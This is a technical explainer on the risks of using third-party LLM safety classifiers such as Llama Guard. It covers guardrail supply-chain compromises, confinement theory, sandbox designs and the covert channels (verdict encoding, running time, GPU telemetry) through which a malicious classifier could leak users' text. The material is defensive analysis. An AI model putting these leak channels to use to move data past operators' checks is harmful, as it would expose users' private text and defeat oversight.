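# What sandboxing a third-party safety classifier does and does not assure in an LLM deployment

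## What is a third-party safety classifier, and how can it harm the operator who uses it?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model or program that reads a prompt or response and returns a judgement on whether it breaks a safety policy. Companies that run services on large language models (operators) put a classifier beside the main model because the main model will sometimes answer requests it should refuse. They often take the classifier from another firm (the supplier) instead of training their own. The supplier's software then reads what the operator's users type, and its judgements determine what gets through. A sandbox, which limits the memory, files, network and system calls a program can reach, helps with the risk from the classifier's access to users' text, but does far less about the risk from relying on its judgements.

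### What the classifier returns

Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, is a convenient example because anyone who accepts the licence can download it and its output is simple. Version 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It is an LLM that Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, and then trained to label content. The operator's software gives it a prompt that contains a task statement, a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs text in which the first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2". In Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card, the test question is "how do I make a bomb?" and the output is "unsafe", then "S9", the code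 for indiscriminate weapons. A classifier's verdict is its output for one input.

The 14 categories run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). Meta based the list on a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added S14 itself. The categories are ordinary text in the prompt, so the operator can rewrite them. A health-information service would probably have to rewrite S6, which covers specialised medical advice. The operator would have to test whether the model follows a rewritten category as well as the ones Meta trained it on.

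Some classifiers return a number. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that Llama Guard can too, because the probability of the first output token can serve as a score for "unsafe", which the operator then compares with a threshold. Whether the output is text or a number, other software has to turn it into a decision, and small choices in that software matter. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* says that its wrapper for Llama Guard 3 sets the flag "valid" to false if the generated text contains the word "unsafe" and to true otherwise, so an empty or garbled output counts as valid.

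The operator's software determines what happens after the verdict. It may reject the request, replace the offending words, or log the event and let the text through.

### Where it sits

Operators can place a classifier before the main model, after it, or around the tools the model uses. Input filtering checks the user's prompt and stops harmful requests before the model processes them. Output filtering checks the response, so the model can still handle a harmful prompt safely, for example by declining, and the user sees that response. Operators can also run both. In some internal tests, Meta found that input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

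More recently, classifiers have also been used to check tool calls. An LLM working as an agent calls other software to run a search, execute code or query a database, and a classifier can inspect each call before it runs. Category S14 is meant for this check and covers attempts to break out of the environment in which code executes. Commercial products can inspect more. The documentation for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for LLM traffic, describes sending attached files, tool calls and tool results, along with prompts and responses, to the security platform Ovalix.

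Where the classifier sits in the deployment determines how much data it receives. Even a filter that only judges outputs also receives prompts, since a classifier like Llama Guard needs the user's message as context to judge a response. A classifier around tool calls may receive whatever the tool fetched, which in a business could be customer records.

### How operators obtain one

Operators get classifiers as hosted APIs, downloaded weights, software packages, or gateway plug-ins. The form determines who else sees the text being classified and who can change the classifier after the operator has tested it.

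With a hosted API, the operator sends each text to a server and gets a verdict back. OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails all work this way. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes them as black boxes that compute a risk score and compare it with a preset threshold. The host sees every text and can replace the model or change an internal threshold at any time, without any action by the operator. The host and the supplier can be different companies. For example, NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* documents a hosted copy of Meta's classifier, which NVIDIA neither owns nor developed.

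With downloaded weights, by contrast, the operator copies the file of model parameters to its own machine. Nobody outside needs to see the text, and the file stays the same until the operator replaces it. But the weights need software to run. One recipe on Llama Guard 4's download page fixes the version of that software. The recipes for two popular model servers, vLLM and SGLang, do not, and one of them pulls a container image tagged "latest". An operator who follows those two recipes may run the same weights under different code after the next installation.

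A software package is a library that the operator installs from a public registry such as PyPI, the main registry for Python. Unless the operator arranges otherwise, the package runs inside the operator's own process and can read any files and keys that process can read. It can classify text without sending it off the machine, but nothing about a package prevents it from sending the text elsewhere. Any new release can change the classifier, and anyone who obtains the publishing credentials can issue a release. Add-ons can increase the number of people able to change what runs. Guardrails AI, a Python framework for checking LLM inputs and outputs, had an installer for extra checks that ran any script named in the manifest on its online hub. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, anyone able to publish on that hub could therefore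 run code on the operator's machine.

The last form, the gateway plug-in, puts two outside parties in the path. A gateway is a proxy through which the operator routes all its LLM traffic, so the gateway's code handles every prompt and response, and the plug-in connects that traffic to a classifier. LiteLLM lists dozens of these plug-ins, and they differ a good deal in what they send away:

- HiddenLayer's plug-in sends every request and response to HiddenLayer's own service.
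- RepelloAI's Argus is a cloud service, and the operator's policies live in a dashboard there.
- PromptGuard offers a version that the operator can host.
- Alice's plug-in forwards the request to Alice's servers, which decide what in it is worth evaluating.

Changes can come from the gateway's maintainers, the supplier's servers, or anyone with access to the dashboard. An operator's sandbox cannot confine a program that runs on someone else's computer.

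### Lampson's two injuries

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer program that calls a service program belonging to someone else. Even if the customer blocked all unauthorised access, so that the service received only the data it needed, the service could still harm the customer in two ways. It "may not perform as advertised", or it may leak, which Lampson defined as transmitting the customer's input to the service's owner. A third-party safety classifier fits this description closely, because the operator cannot withhold the text that the classifier has to judge.

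Lampson thought leaks were easier to prevent by technical means than bad performance. For bad performance, he saw no "general technical solution short of program certification". He did not define program certification, but the term most naturally means demonstrating that a program meets its specification. For leaks, he saw "some hope for technical safeguards", and he spent the rest of his short note on them, ending with rules for keeping a program confined.

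He also noted that a service that performs badly leaves incorrect outputs, which the customer can use to claim restitution, while a service that leaks usually leaves no evidence. This was part of his case for treating leaks as the problem that needs technical prevention. The contrast is weaker for classifiers, because some wrong verdicts are harder to notice than others.

### Misses and false blocks

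A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Verdict: "safe" | Verdict: "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful text** | Miss (false negative) | Correct block |
| **Harmless text** | Correct pass | False block (false positive) |

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier passes, or one minus its recall. The false-block rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Kumar and colleagues write both as probabilities conditional on whether the text is harmful or safe. Both rates are needed to judge a classifier, because a program that answered "safe" to everything would have a false-block rate of zero but miss every harmful text.

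The operator can trade false blocks against misses by adjusting the threshold applied to the classifier's score. A higher threshold lets more text through, so false blocks fall and misses rise. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, hypothesise that any attempt to reduce misses must also reduce usefulness or usability. This follows almost by definition for a single classifier with an adjustable threshold, but a better classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds. Measuring how many errors real classifiers make is difficult.

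Both definitions assume that somebody knows which texts are harmful. Whether a text is harmful depends on the policy, and sometimes on facts outside the text. Defamation (S5) requires a false statement about a living person, and the elections category (S13) concerns incorrect information about voting, so a classifier may need current knowledge that it lacks. Meta recommends more complex systems for operators to whom these categories matter a great deal.

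An operator is more likely to learn of a false block than a miss, because a user who is refused an innocent question may complain, while a user who got a harmful answer has little reason to report it. In the operator's log, the mistaken "safe" verdict looks like all the others. The evidence exists, as Lampson said it would, but someone has to go back and read the text to find it.

An operator harmed by Llama Guard 4's wrong verdicts would also have little claim to compensation. Meta supplies the model "as is", and the licence disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, including fitness for a particular purpose. It also makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the model suits the use. Paid services may offer better terms.

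### A compromised guardrail package

A classifier can leak data even when its supplier is honest. On the evening of 11 May 2026, Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version (0.10.1) of the Guardrails AI package on PyPI. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV, *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). The code stole credentials, used them to spread to every other package it could reach, and tried to stay on the machine, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026). The maintainers told anyone who had installed it to treat the whole host as potentially compromised. Gurucul, a security vendor, cites the project's security notice in tracing the attack to a GitHub access token stolen from an employee.

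In this incident, hostile code reached operators under the name of a guardrail they trusted. Unless something confines it, such code can read prompts as easily as credentials. The malware targeted credentials, and nobody has documented the theft of any prompts. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems, but that is little evidence about the machines of people who installed the package. Checking the package's origin would not necessarily have exposed the malware. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reported that malicious packages from TanStack, another project hit in the same campaign, carried valid signed build records because the attacker had published them through the project's own release pipeline.

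Gateways have had the same problem. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an outside domain (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). The attackers got in through a compromised vulnerability scanner that ran in the company's build system, where it could read the credentials for publishing releases (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Customers using the official container image were not affected because it fixed the versions of its components. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October attackers pushed a malicious version to the container registry as well as to PyPI, so the same precaution would not have protected anyone who took the new release.

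That month an attacker also reached Tensorlake, a company that sells sandboxes for running AI agents and AI-generated code. On 8 October researchers found malware in the package that developers install to use its service. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the isolation was not breached. The malware ran during installation, on the developers' machines and outside the sandbox.

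## What does a sandbox guarantee about the text a classifier reads?

The malicious packages of 2026 could read files on the machines where they ran and send the contents over the network. A sandbox can block both. But a classifier has to read the text it judges, so the sandbox can only control where that text goes afterwards. Confinement means that a program cannot pass its input to anyone but its caller, and an exact definition has to cover everything the supplier might observe from outside.

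### Non-interference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the standard definition in 1982 under the name non-interference. Applied to a classifier, it compares two runs of the same program. Let x be the text that the classifier reads. Let p be everything else that affects the run, including the code, the weights, the policy and the program's state when the text arrives. Let O(x, p) be everything the supplier can observe about the run, such as network packets, files and invoices. The classifier is confined if

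O(x, p) = O(x′, p) for all texts x and x′ and every p.

This condition means that replacing one user's message with any other changes nothing the supplier can see. The supplier therefore learns nothing about the message from the run. If the classifier uses random numbers, the probability distribution of what the supplier sees must be the same for every message.

The definition needs two runs because a single run may not reveal a leak. A classifier that sends its supplier an identical packet every hour satisfies the definition, but one that sends the packet only when a message mentions a merger does not. The second classifier leaks information even when it sends nothing, because the supplier can then infer that no message mentioned a merger. An operator who reads the traffic log may find nothing suspicious in either case, so confidence in confinement has to come from the sandbox's design,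 not from watching the traffic.

Practical designs usually guarantee slightly less than the formula. Hiding a text's length requires padding every text to the maximum length, so many designs reveal the length, and the equation then holds only for texts of equal length. Practical designs also assume that the supplier never sees the verdict, which goes to the operator and depends on x. The formula doesn't cover whether the verdict is right, so a program that returned "safe" for every input would satisfy it.

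### Lampson's rules

Lampson gave examples of how a service might leak a customer's data to the service's owner. It could remember the data until the owner called it, write the data to a file, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could also encode the data in its bill, or vary how much it computed and how often it used the disk, which would slow other programs by amounts the owner could measure.

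His oddest example uses file locks. Some systems prevent one program from reading a file while another is writing it. The service opens such a file to signal one value and closes it to signal the other, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file. With two more files serving as clocks, the programs can exchange a stream of bits, although the service never writes anything.

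Lampson's rules for preventing these leaks are short:

| Rule | What it requires | Leak it closes |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The program keeps nothing from one call to the next | Storing a text until the owner calls |
| Total isolation | The program calls no other program, including the operating system | Files, messages and locks |
| Transitivity | Any untrusted program that it calls must be confined too | Handing the text to a helper that leaks it |
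| Masking | The caller determines what goes into the bill and into covert channels | Bills and system load |
| Enforcement | The operating system makes the program keep to the caller's choices | A program that ignores those choices |

A covert channel carries information through something not meant for communication, such as the load on the machine. A program with no memory and total isolation is confined, but Lampson thought total isolation impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. Transitivity relaxes total isolation by allowing calls to trusted programs. The operating system then becomes part of the trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Its developers must find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list the channels in even a moderately complex system.

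Masking lets the customer determine the bill. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, in which the customer works out the price from the vendor's published rates and the vendor can refuse the job. A flat monthly fee would work for a classifier, whereas the supplier could use a per-token charge to estimate how much text the classifier processed. Enforcing masking may require slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk reads. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

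Lampson also treated confinement as something the customer imposes on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. An operator can therefore confine a classifier without seeing its source code or getting its supplier's cooperation. Lampson accepted that some programs would stop working under these restrictions.

### How Ryoan confines a module

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox that follows most of these rules. One of its test applications ran email through the spam filter DSPAM and the virus scanner ClamAV, which, like a safety classifier, read private text and return a judgement. Ryoan was designed for cases where the user trusts neither the author of a program nor the owner of the machine it runs on, and the two may collude. It therefore runs each sandbox inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects so that the machine's owner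 cannot read or alter it. An operator who runs a classifier on its own hardware needs the sandbox but not the enclave.

Ryoan first checks the machine code of the third-party program, which Hunt and colleagues call a module. It uses the validator from Native Client, Google's sandbox for compiled programs. The validator disassembles the module and accepts it only if its memory accesses stay within its own address range and its jumps go to permitted targets. Ryoan also forbids modules to contain enclave instructions, and it forbids them to generate code while running because the validator cannot check that code in advance.

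The module then initialises. During this phase it may read files and use the network, because it has not yet seen any user data and can leak only its own. ClamAV loads its virus database at this point. An operator who copied the design would have to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox from the start, because a module with network access, like the malicious Guardrails AI release, could steal any it found.

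Once the module signals that it is ready for input, Ryoan reads the whole input into memory before handing it over. From then on, the module cannot reach the operating system through any system call. Blocking only the obviously dangerous calls would not be enough, because a module that could still read files normally, for example, could encode the user's text in the number and size of its reads.

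Most programs need files and memory, so Ryoan supplies both from inside the enclave. The module can use files that Ryoan loaded in advance, and it can create temporary ones, as ClamAV does when it extracts objects from a PDF. All of these files stay in memory, because the operating system could learn something by watching which parts of a file the module read from disk. A module whose database does not fit in memory therefore cannot run unless its author splits it up.

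The length of an output could also carry information. Ryoan pads or cuts each output to a length that depends only on the length of the input, using a formula fixed in the configuration that the user approves. The spam filter's output is as long as the email plus a constant amount of space for the rating. Padding would be easier for a safety classifier like Llama Guard, since its longest output, "unsafe" followed by all 14 category codes, fits in one short line.

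After each request, Ryoan restores the module's memory to a copy saved after initialisation and deletes the temporary files, so nothing from one email is left when the next arrives. A module that kept its memory could store a password from one email and leak it gradually while processing others. Data also moves between modules in one direction only, without loops, so no module processes the same input twice.

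Hunt and colleagues did not try to close channels through the processor's caches, and they left a fixed running time to future work. They also acknowledge that Ryoan cannot verify that a module performs the function its author claims. Ryoan records which modules handled each input, which could help a user who later learns that a particular version of a module was faulty.

### What confinement cost in Ryoan

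The evaluation compared four applications running under Ryoan with the same applications on ordinary Linux.

| Application | Input | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| Health analysis | 20,000 records of 1.4 KB | 419% |
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |

The amount of work per request explains much of the spread. A health record took about a millisecond to process, so the fixed overhead of buffering, padding and resetting dominated, while an image took about two seconds. Resets alone added 55% to the health application but only 3% to image recognition.

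Resetting is still much faster than restarting. Resetting ClamAV took less than 10 milliseconds, while loading its database after a restart took 24 seconds. Scanning an email took about 0.124 seconds, so restarting for every email would have meant spending almost 200 times as long on loading as on scanning.

These figures are partly estimates. The researchers used a laptop whose processor lacked some of the enclave instructions that Ryoan needs, so they added delays to simulate the time those instructions would take. If the instructions were as slow as entering and leaving an enclave, the email application would take another 25% longer and image recognition another 7%.

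An LLM classifier does a lot of computation per request, which suggests that its relative overhead would be closer to image recognition's than to health analysis's. But Ryoan could not have run one. Native Client gives a module 4 GB of address space, while Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters occupy 24 GB at two bytes each. The prototype also could not use a GPU.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

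Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine the way an enclave protects a single process. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that the owner of the host cannot read it, and the protected area can also include some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100. An operator can run standard LLM software inside such a confidential virtual machine without Ryoan's memory limits.

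This protection keeps the host out of the virtual machine, but it does not stop a program inside from sending text to the program's author. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, states that the owner of the data has to trust whoever supplied the model unless the owner can check that the software keeps the data contained. A sandbox inside the virtual machine is one way to contain the data.

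Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential AI services, combines the two. According to version 1.2 of the documentation for its Continuum system, each server is a confidential virtual machine with a minimal operating system, and the code that runs the model sits in a gVisor sandbox. gVisor handles that code's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the operating system's kernel. In Continuum, it also blocks network traffic.

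A prompt reaches the virtual machine encrypted. An encryption proxy decrypts it and passes it to the sandbox, where the model processes it on the GPU. The proxy encrypts the response and returns it to the user. According to the documentation for version 1.0, the code that runs the model can communicate only with the GPU and this proxy. Edgeless Systems uses the sandbox because that code comes from outside projects such as vLLM, which release updates too often for it to be practical to review each one. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that its supplier updates every few weeks.

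Edgeless's architecture pages do not describe two of Ryoan's measures, padded outputs and a reset after each request. The reset may matter more. LLM servers normally handle many requests at once and often keep results from earlier prompts to save computation, which breaks Lampson's rule against memory. A malicious server could store customers' prompts. Its author could then pose as a customer and send a particular phrase, and the server would return the stored text in a properly encrypted response. A malicious safety classifier's author would gain less from this, because an outsider sees at most the effect of a verdict. A reset like Ryoan's would also have to clear the GPU's memory.

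Google's Encrypted Zone is closer to Ryoan in how it tracks data. It runs closed-source programs in sandboxes that have no direct network access, and a small open-source program controls everything that enters or leaves them. According to Google's *System overview*, a closed-source program that has received a user's private data can release it only to that user, in encrypted form, or through an audited component permitted to release it. A classifier's verdict normally goes to the operator, so a classifier that reads users' private messages would presumably need such a component to pass the verdict on.

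Anthropic has explored a different arrangement, in which a small trusted program decrypts the data, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. Most of the inference server never handles readable text, so less code needs confining and developers can change the rest often without putting the data at risk. The arrangement suits a company that writes its own inference software better than an operator who receives a complete classifier from someone else.

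One weak point of a sandbox inside a virtual machine is the virtual machine's own kernel, which is large and which a malicious program can attack through system calls. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels. The main operating system keeps the highest level. The untrusted program runs at a lower one, behind a small proxy kernel that can inspect its system calls before forwarding them.

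Cabin slowed two sets of benchmark programs by about 5% and 10%, although individual system calls took several times as long. Its protection still depends on the main operating system and does not cover leaks through hardware. Cabin also forwards the system calls that its policy permits, so the operator has to write a policy strict enough to keep the text from leaving the sandbox.

A supplier may also want to train its classifier on the operator's traffic. Non-interference rules this out, because something derived from the text has to reach the supplier. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes CITADEL++, a system for this situation. It assumes that the model owner's training code may be malicious, so it runs the code without network access and with its own isolated files. The results of training can leave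 only through a component that adds enough random noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single person's data. This guarantee, called differential privacy, is weaker than non-interference, but it quantifies the loss of privacy.

Sandboxing took between 1.9% and 56.2% of the running time in CITADEL++. With the same batch size, the overhead was 44.3% for a three-layer network, 8.8% for a larger image model and 3.6% for a 12-layer language model. This fits the pattern in Ryoan, where confinement adds a smaller relative overhead to heavier computation. CITADEL++ does not fully address covert channels.

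*OpenPcc* (2026) measured the overhead of running an LLM rather than training one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Intel TDX and an H100, its security layer added a single-digit percentage to the GPU time for a pass through the model. That figure excludes the overhead of the confidential hardware itself, so the total would be somewhat higher.

### Containers, gVisor, micro-virtual machines and WebAssembly

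Most operators who run a classifier on their own machines do not need to hide its input from the machine's owner, so they can use an ordinary sandbox. The main types differ in what the operator has to trust and in how a program reaches the GPU.

| Type | Trusted base | GPU access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, container software and GPU driver | Through the host's driver | Very low |
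| gVisor | gVisor, the host's kernel beneath it and the GPU driver | Through a proxy, for selected driver versions | Slower system calls; little effect on GPU work, according to its makers |
| Micro-virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor's virtualisation features | The host can hand over a whole GPU | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel |
| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime and any functions the host offers | None unless the host adds an interface | Slower computation and work to adapt the software |

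A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from the rest of the system. All containers on a machine share that kernel, so a flaw in it may let a program escape. Flaws in GPU software can do the same. *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, a blog post by the container-security vendor Edera, mentions vulnerabilities that researchers at Wiz found in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which allowed a specially made container image to break out.

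gVisor puts a layer between the program and the host's kernel. For GPU work, its developers added a proxy that passes requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* claims that the overhead is negligible, which is plausible when most of the time goes on arithmetic inside the GPU. The driver stays in the trusted base, however. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor does not protect against every vulnerability in NVIDIA's driver. It also advises against letting several sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. An operator who follows this advice cannot fill a half-idle GPU with other people's code.

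Micro-virtual machines are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. Kata Containers, an open-source project, wraps each group of containers in one, so the program inside has its own kernel. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a setup in which the host passes a whole GPU to the virtual machine. The classifier's GPU driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of the guest but still has to get past the hypervisor. This is probably the strongest option in the table for an LLM classifier on a dedicated GPU.

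WebAssembly is a format for compiled code in which a program can use only its own memory and call only functions that the host has given it. It is the closest current equivalent of Native Client, which Google dropped in favour of WebAssembly. A WebAssembly program that is given no host functions comes close to Lampson's total isolation. The format suits small classifiers that run on a CPU, such as keyword filters or compact neural networks. A model with billions of parameters would usually be too slow without a GPU interface, and adding one enlarges the trusted base again.

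None of these types confines anything until the operator configures it properly. A micro-virtual machine with an open internet connection can send out every prompt it receives. Shared storage is easier to overlook. Docker gives each of its AI agent sandboxes a separate kernel, but also offers an optional writable folder that persists on the host and is shared between sandboxes. A classifier with such a folder would have the memory that Lampson's first rule forbids.

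A sandbox can also restrict less by default than an operator expects. llamafile, a program for running language models locally, restricts its own system calls by default, but the user has to turn on its limits on reading files, according to its *Security* page. On Windows and macOS, the same restrictions have no effect, and the program only logs a message saying so. An operator who tested the sandbox on a Linux server would learn little about how it works on a developer's Windows or macOS laptop.

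### Why a hosted API is out of reach

All these sandboxes require the operator to control the machine, or at least to be able to check what runs on it. A downloaded classifier can run where the operator keeps the text, but a hosted API requires the operator to send the text to the supplier. O(x, p) then contains x itself, so the equation fails for any two different texts. The operator can encrypt the connection and sign a contract that forbids storage, but neither limits what the supplier's server does with the text after decrypting it.

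Suppliers have a reason to prefer hosting because it keeps their weights secret. NVIDIA proposes a reference design for shipping a model without revealing it. The model arrives at the customer's site encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a confidential virtual machine whose hardware and software have passed a check. The customer controls which inputs enter, where outputs go and what anyone may log.

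In this design, the operator owns the machine but cannot look inside the virtual machine on it, though the operator can still control its network connections. The virtual machine must contact the key service when it starts, and the operator could allow that connection and then cut it before the first prompt arrives. Ryoan similarly lets a module initialise freely and confines it afterwards.

Alternatively, the supplier can keep hosting the classifier but run it in a confidential virtual machine with a sandbox inside, as Edgeless does for other models. The operator then needs proof from the hardware of what the host is running. Even with that proof, the host learns something about each request. Tinfoil, which hosts models this way, says in its *Security and Privacy FAQ* that it cannot read prompts or responses, but that what it can see includes the timing of network packets, the number of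 bytes and the number of input and output tokens.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the problem, because it lets a server compute on text that it cannot decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet ready for the scale and speed that AI models require. An NVIDIA speaker quoted by Superuser said that cryptographic methods are often orders of magnitude slower for deep learning. There is little time for slower computation when a classifier has to approve each message before the user sees a reply.

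### Model files that run code

An operator who downloads only a classifier's weights may still be downloading a program. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and these can include importing a function and calling it with arguments given in the file. An attacker can therefore make the file run a shell command as soon as someone loads it, before the classifier has classified any messages.

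Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, has no way to specify a function call. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in the loader.

Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default refused pickle files that call functions outside an approved list. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a researcher found a way around it, so operators running those versions should not rely on it.

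Choosing safetensors does not protect an operator who also runs code supplied with the model. Some suppliers publish the weights with Python files that define an unusual architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the operator sets the "trust_remote_code" option.

Loading an unsafe file is much less dangerous inside a sandbox with no credentials or user data. The risk is greatest when a developer tries a new classifier outside the sandbox, where the Tensorlake malware ran.

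If the supplier provides a weights-only file for a standard architecture, it contributes only numbers and no code. Any code that could send the text elsewhere is therefore in the inference software, which the sandbox has to confine. The supplier still determines what the model outputs for each text, and no file format restricts that.

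## What can a confined classifier still leak?

A sandbox can cut a classifier off from the network and the disk, but it has to let the verdict out because the operator needs it. A malicious classifier can base that verdict on anything in the text. For example, it could return "unsafe" for every harmless message that names a particular company, and anyone who saw the verdict would learn something about the message. The operator cannot close this channel without giving up the classifier, but can limit how much information goes through it.

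### How many bits a verdict can carry

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that a classifier can return V different verdicts and that an observer can tell T different running times apart. The observer sees one of at most V × T combinations, so a single request reveals at most

log2(V × T) bits

about the text. This limit applies however cleverly the supplier wrote the program, provided the observer sees only the verdict and the time. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a program that always stops after one of eight preset intervals, which adds three bits because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2.

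| What the observer sees | Combinations | Bits per request | Total for a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "unsafe" | 2 | 1 | 125 kB |
| A score from 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | 6.7 | 830 kB |
| Any subset of 14 category codes | 16,384 | 14 | 1.75 MB |
| Any subset of the codes, and one of eight running times | 131,072 | 17 | 2.1 MB |
| The codes in any order | About 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 37.8 | 4.7 MB |
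| A 100-token explanation | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 | 208 MB |

The subsets include the empty one, which means "safe". If the operator's software passes on the codes in the order the model wrote them, the order can carry information too, and the capacity more than doubles. The last row assumes the model can choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 at each step. Readable sentences carry much less than that, but a malicious classifier could quote the user's message in its explanation.

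In a service with a million requests a day, the smallest channel in the table, at one bit per request, carries 125 kilobytes daily, or about 20,000 words of plain text. If the sandbox resets the classifier after every request, each bit can only describe the message the classifier has just read. The supplier could still learn one fact about each of the million messages, such as whether it mentions a takeover, but could not assemble a long document from the bits.

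A malicious supplier also has to avoid attracting attention. To leak a full bit per verdict, its classifier would have to answer "unsafe" about half the time, and users would soon complain. If the classifier flags only 1% of messages, each verdict carries at most 0.08 bits on average, or about 10 kilobytes over a million requests. Running time is a better channel, since a correct verdict that arrives slightly late does not look suspicious.

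### Who has to be watching

The leak matters only if someone outside can observe it. The supplier might see verdicts in logs that the operator sends for technical support, and a log of a day's verdicts can carry a million bits. The supplier might also see a bill, although Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the information in each to "a few bits or tens of bits". An operator who reports a false block and attaches the message gives the supplier the text directly, without a covert channel.

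Telemetry, the performance data that software publishes automatically, is a less obvious channel for leaks. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reports each GPU's load, memory use, temperature and power consumption for monitoring. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes scans that found more than 2,000 servers, run by nearly 300 organisations, publishing these readings on the open internet without requiring a login. On such a server, a classifier could signal to its supplier by doing extra work on certain messages, which would raise the reported load. The signal would be faint on a busy server, because each reading covers many requests, but the supplier could collect it without any access to the operator's systems.

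The observer could also be an accomplice who uses the service like any other customer and notes which messages it blocks. With a reset after every request, the accomplice normally sees only verdicts on their own messages and learns nothing about anyone else's. They may learn something about other people's data if the classifier reads it alongside their message. Suppose a company's email agent looks up customer records, and a classifier checks each draft reply together with those records. An outsider can email the agent and see whether a reply arrives, which may reveal one bit about the records.

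Skipping some resets to save time makes accomplices more useful, because the classifier could then leak a stored password through its running time on later messages, as Hunt and colleagues warned. A random ten-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 66 bits, so 66 one-bit signals would be enough to leak it.

### Restricting the verdict and the running time

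The easiest countermeasure is to restrict the verdict to a fixed format. The operator's own software, running outside the sandbox, reads the classifier's output and passes on only permitted values, with any category codes in a fixed order. It also has to convert garbled or late output into one of the existing verdicts, such as "unsafe", because a separate "error" result would raise V, the number of possible results, from 2 to 3 and the capacity from 1 bit to almost 1.6 bits. The operator loses scores and explanations, which help people review disputed decisions, unless it stores them somewhere the supplier cannot read.

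The operator can keep the classifier from leaking information through its running time by setting a deadline before it sees the text and holding back every verdict until then. Hunt and colleagues point out that this adds little delay for programs with predictable running times, such as decision trees, but a lot for others, because every request has to take as long as the slowest. If 99% of requests take 0.1 seconds and the rest take 2 seconds, the average is about 0.12 seconds, but with a fixed deadline every user waits 2 seconds, about 17 times as long.

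Quantised time is a compromise in which the operator allows a few fixed running times and rounds each request up to the next one. Permitting both 0.1 and 2 seconds in this example would bring the average back to 0.12 seconds, but would leak up to one bit per request. The deadline can also depend on the length of the text, so that short messages finish sooner than documents. This leaks nothing more if the observer already knows the length.

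An honest classifier can also leak information through its running time. Llama Guard takes longer to write "unsafe" and a list of codes than to write "safe", so an observer can infer part of the verdict from the delay. Returning every verdict at a fixed deadline for texts of a given length would hide this difference, and should add little delay because even Llama Guard's longest output is short. The added delay would be much greater for a classifier that writes out its reasoning first.

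Holding back the verdict hides the finishing time from users, but another program on the same machine may still detect when the classifier finishes. To prevent this, Hunt and colleagues proposed keeping the processor busy until the deadline, which wastes computing capacity as well as time. In the example above, the operator would need about 17 times as much hardware to handle the same traffic with a single deadline.

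### Randomness, repeated texts and logs

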